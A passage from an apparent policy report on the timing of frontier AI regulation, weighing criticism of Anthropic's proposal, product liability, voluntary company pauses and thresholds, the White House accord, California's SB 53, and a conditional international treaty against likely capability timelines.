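David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Sacks argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the makers of many small custom models cannot. However, Parekh describes the plan as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, so a firm that adapts a small model for its own use would be exempt. The charge is more convincing for a newcomer trying to catch up with Anthropic, because the newcomer would face the full costs as soon as it got close.

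Opponents of regulation are not the only people who suspect Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. A company's interest in a rule does not show that the rule is bad, but it is a reason to let someone else write the details.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would prefer to rely on product liability, which lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. Courts can already hear such cases, so where existing law covers AI, there is no need to wait for a new rule. Europe's stricter version starts on 9 December 2026. Liability works for limited, traceable harms but is poorly suited to a disaster that costs more than everything the company owns, because the threat of a lawsuit cannot deter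 a company from risking damages it could never pay.

### Company commitments

A company can bind itself without waiting for a government, so a voluntary commitment has no legal lag. In November 2026 Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors for the first 14 days after training it. It also delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may extend this delay if its safety work is not good enough by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

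OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is voluntary too. The company wrote the definition and assesses its own models against it. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level.

Bank regulators usually allow a year or more before a stricter rule applies, whereas a company can make or withdraw a commitment within weeks. Anthropic's earlier safety policies included promises to pause under certain conditions. According to Mehta, the February 2026 version replaced these with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Parekh notes that Amodei describes the new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic's 14 days are also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require of everyone, which suggests how much a company will give up while its competitors are free to continue.

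Governments can encourage commitments without making them binding. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, so a breach carries no penalty, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

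California's SB 53 offers a middle course by making a company's published safety framework enforceable while that framework is in effect. But the company can still publish a weaker framework later, and the law gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose an international treaty under which countries would agree on a response before the danger appears. The countries would set a compute threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could halt development if it found the risk unacceptable. Because any halt would depend on that finding, countries that disagree today about how dangerous AI is could still sign.

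The treaty has two advantages over national laws. The supply chain for AI chips crosses borders, so countries will probably need to cooperate to check compliance. A shared rule also reduces the fear that a country with strict rules will lose business to one with looser ones. That fear helped delay the market-risk rules for banks.

A conditional treaty would remove the need for a second negotiation after an alarming test result. Governments would still have to negotiate the treaty itself, ratify it, and pass national laws to give the institutes their powers, since most of them can now only advise. Even the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is much less demanding, could not have entered into force until at least two years after its adoption. If governments settled a conditional treaty by the end of 2027, which would be remarkably fast, and it then took as long as the median financial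 standard, it would first apply in early 2031. That is in time for a capability that arrives at the end of 2032, but more than two years late for one that arrives in mid-2028.
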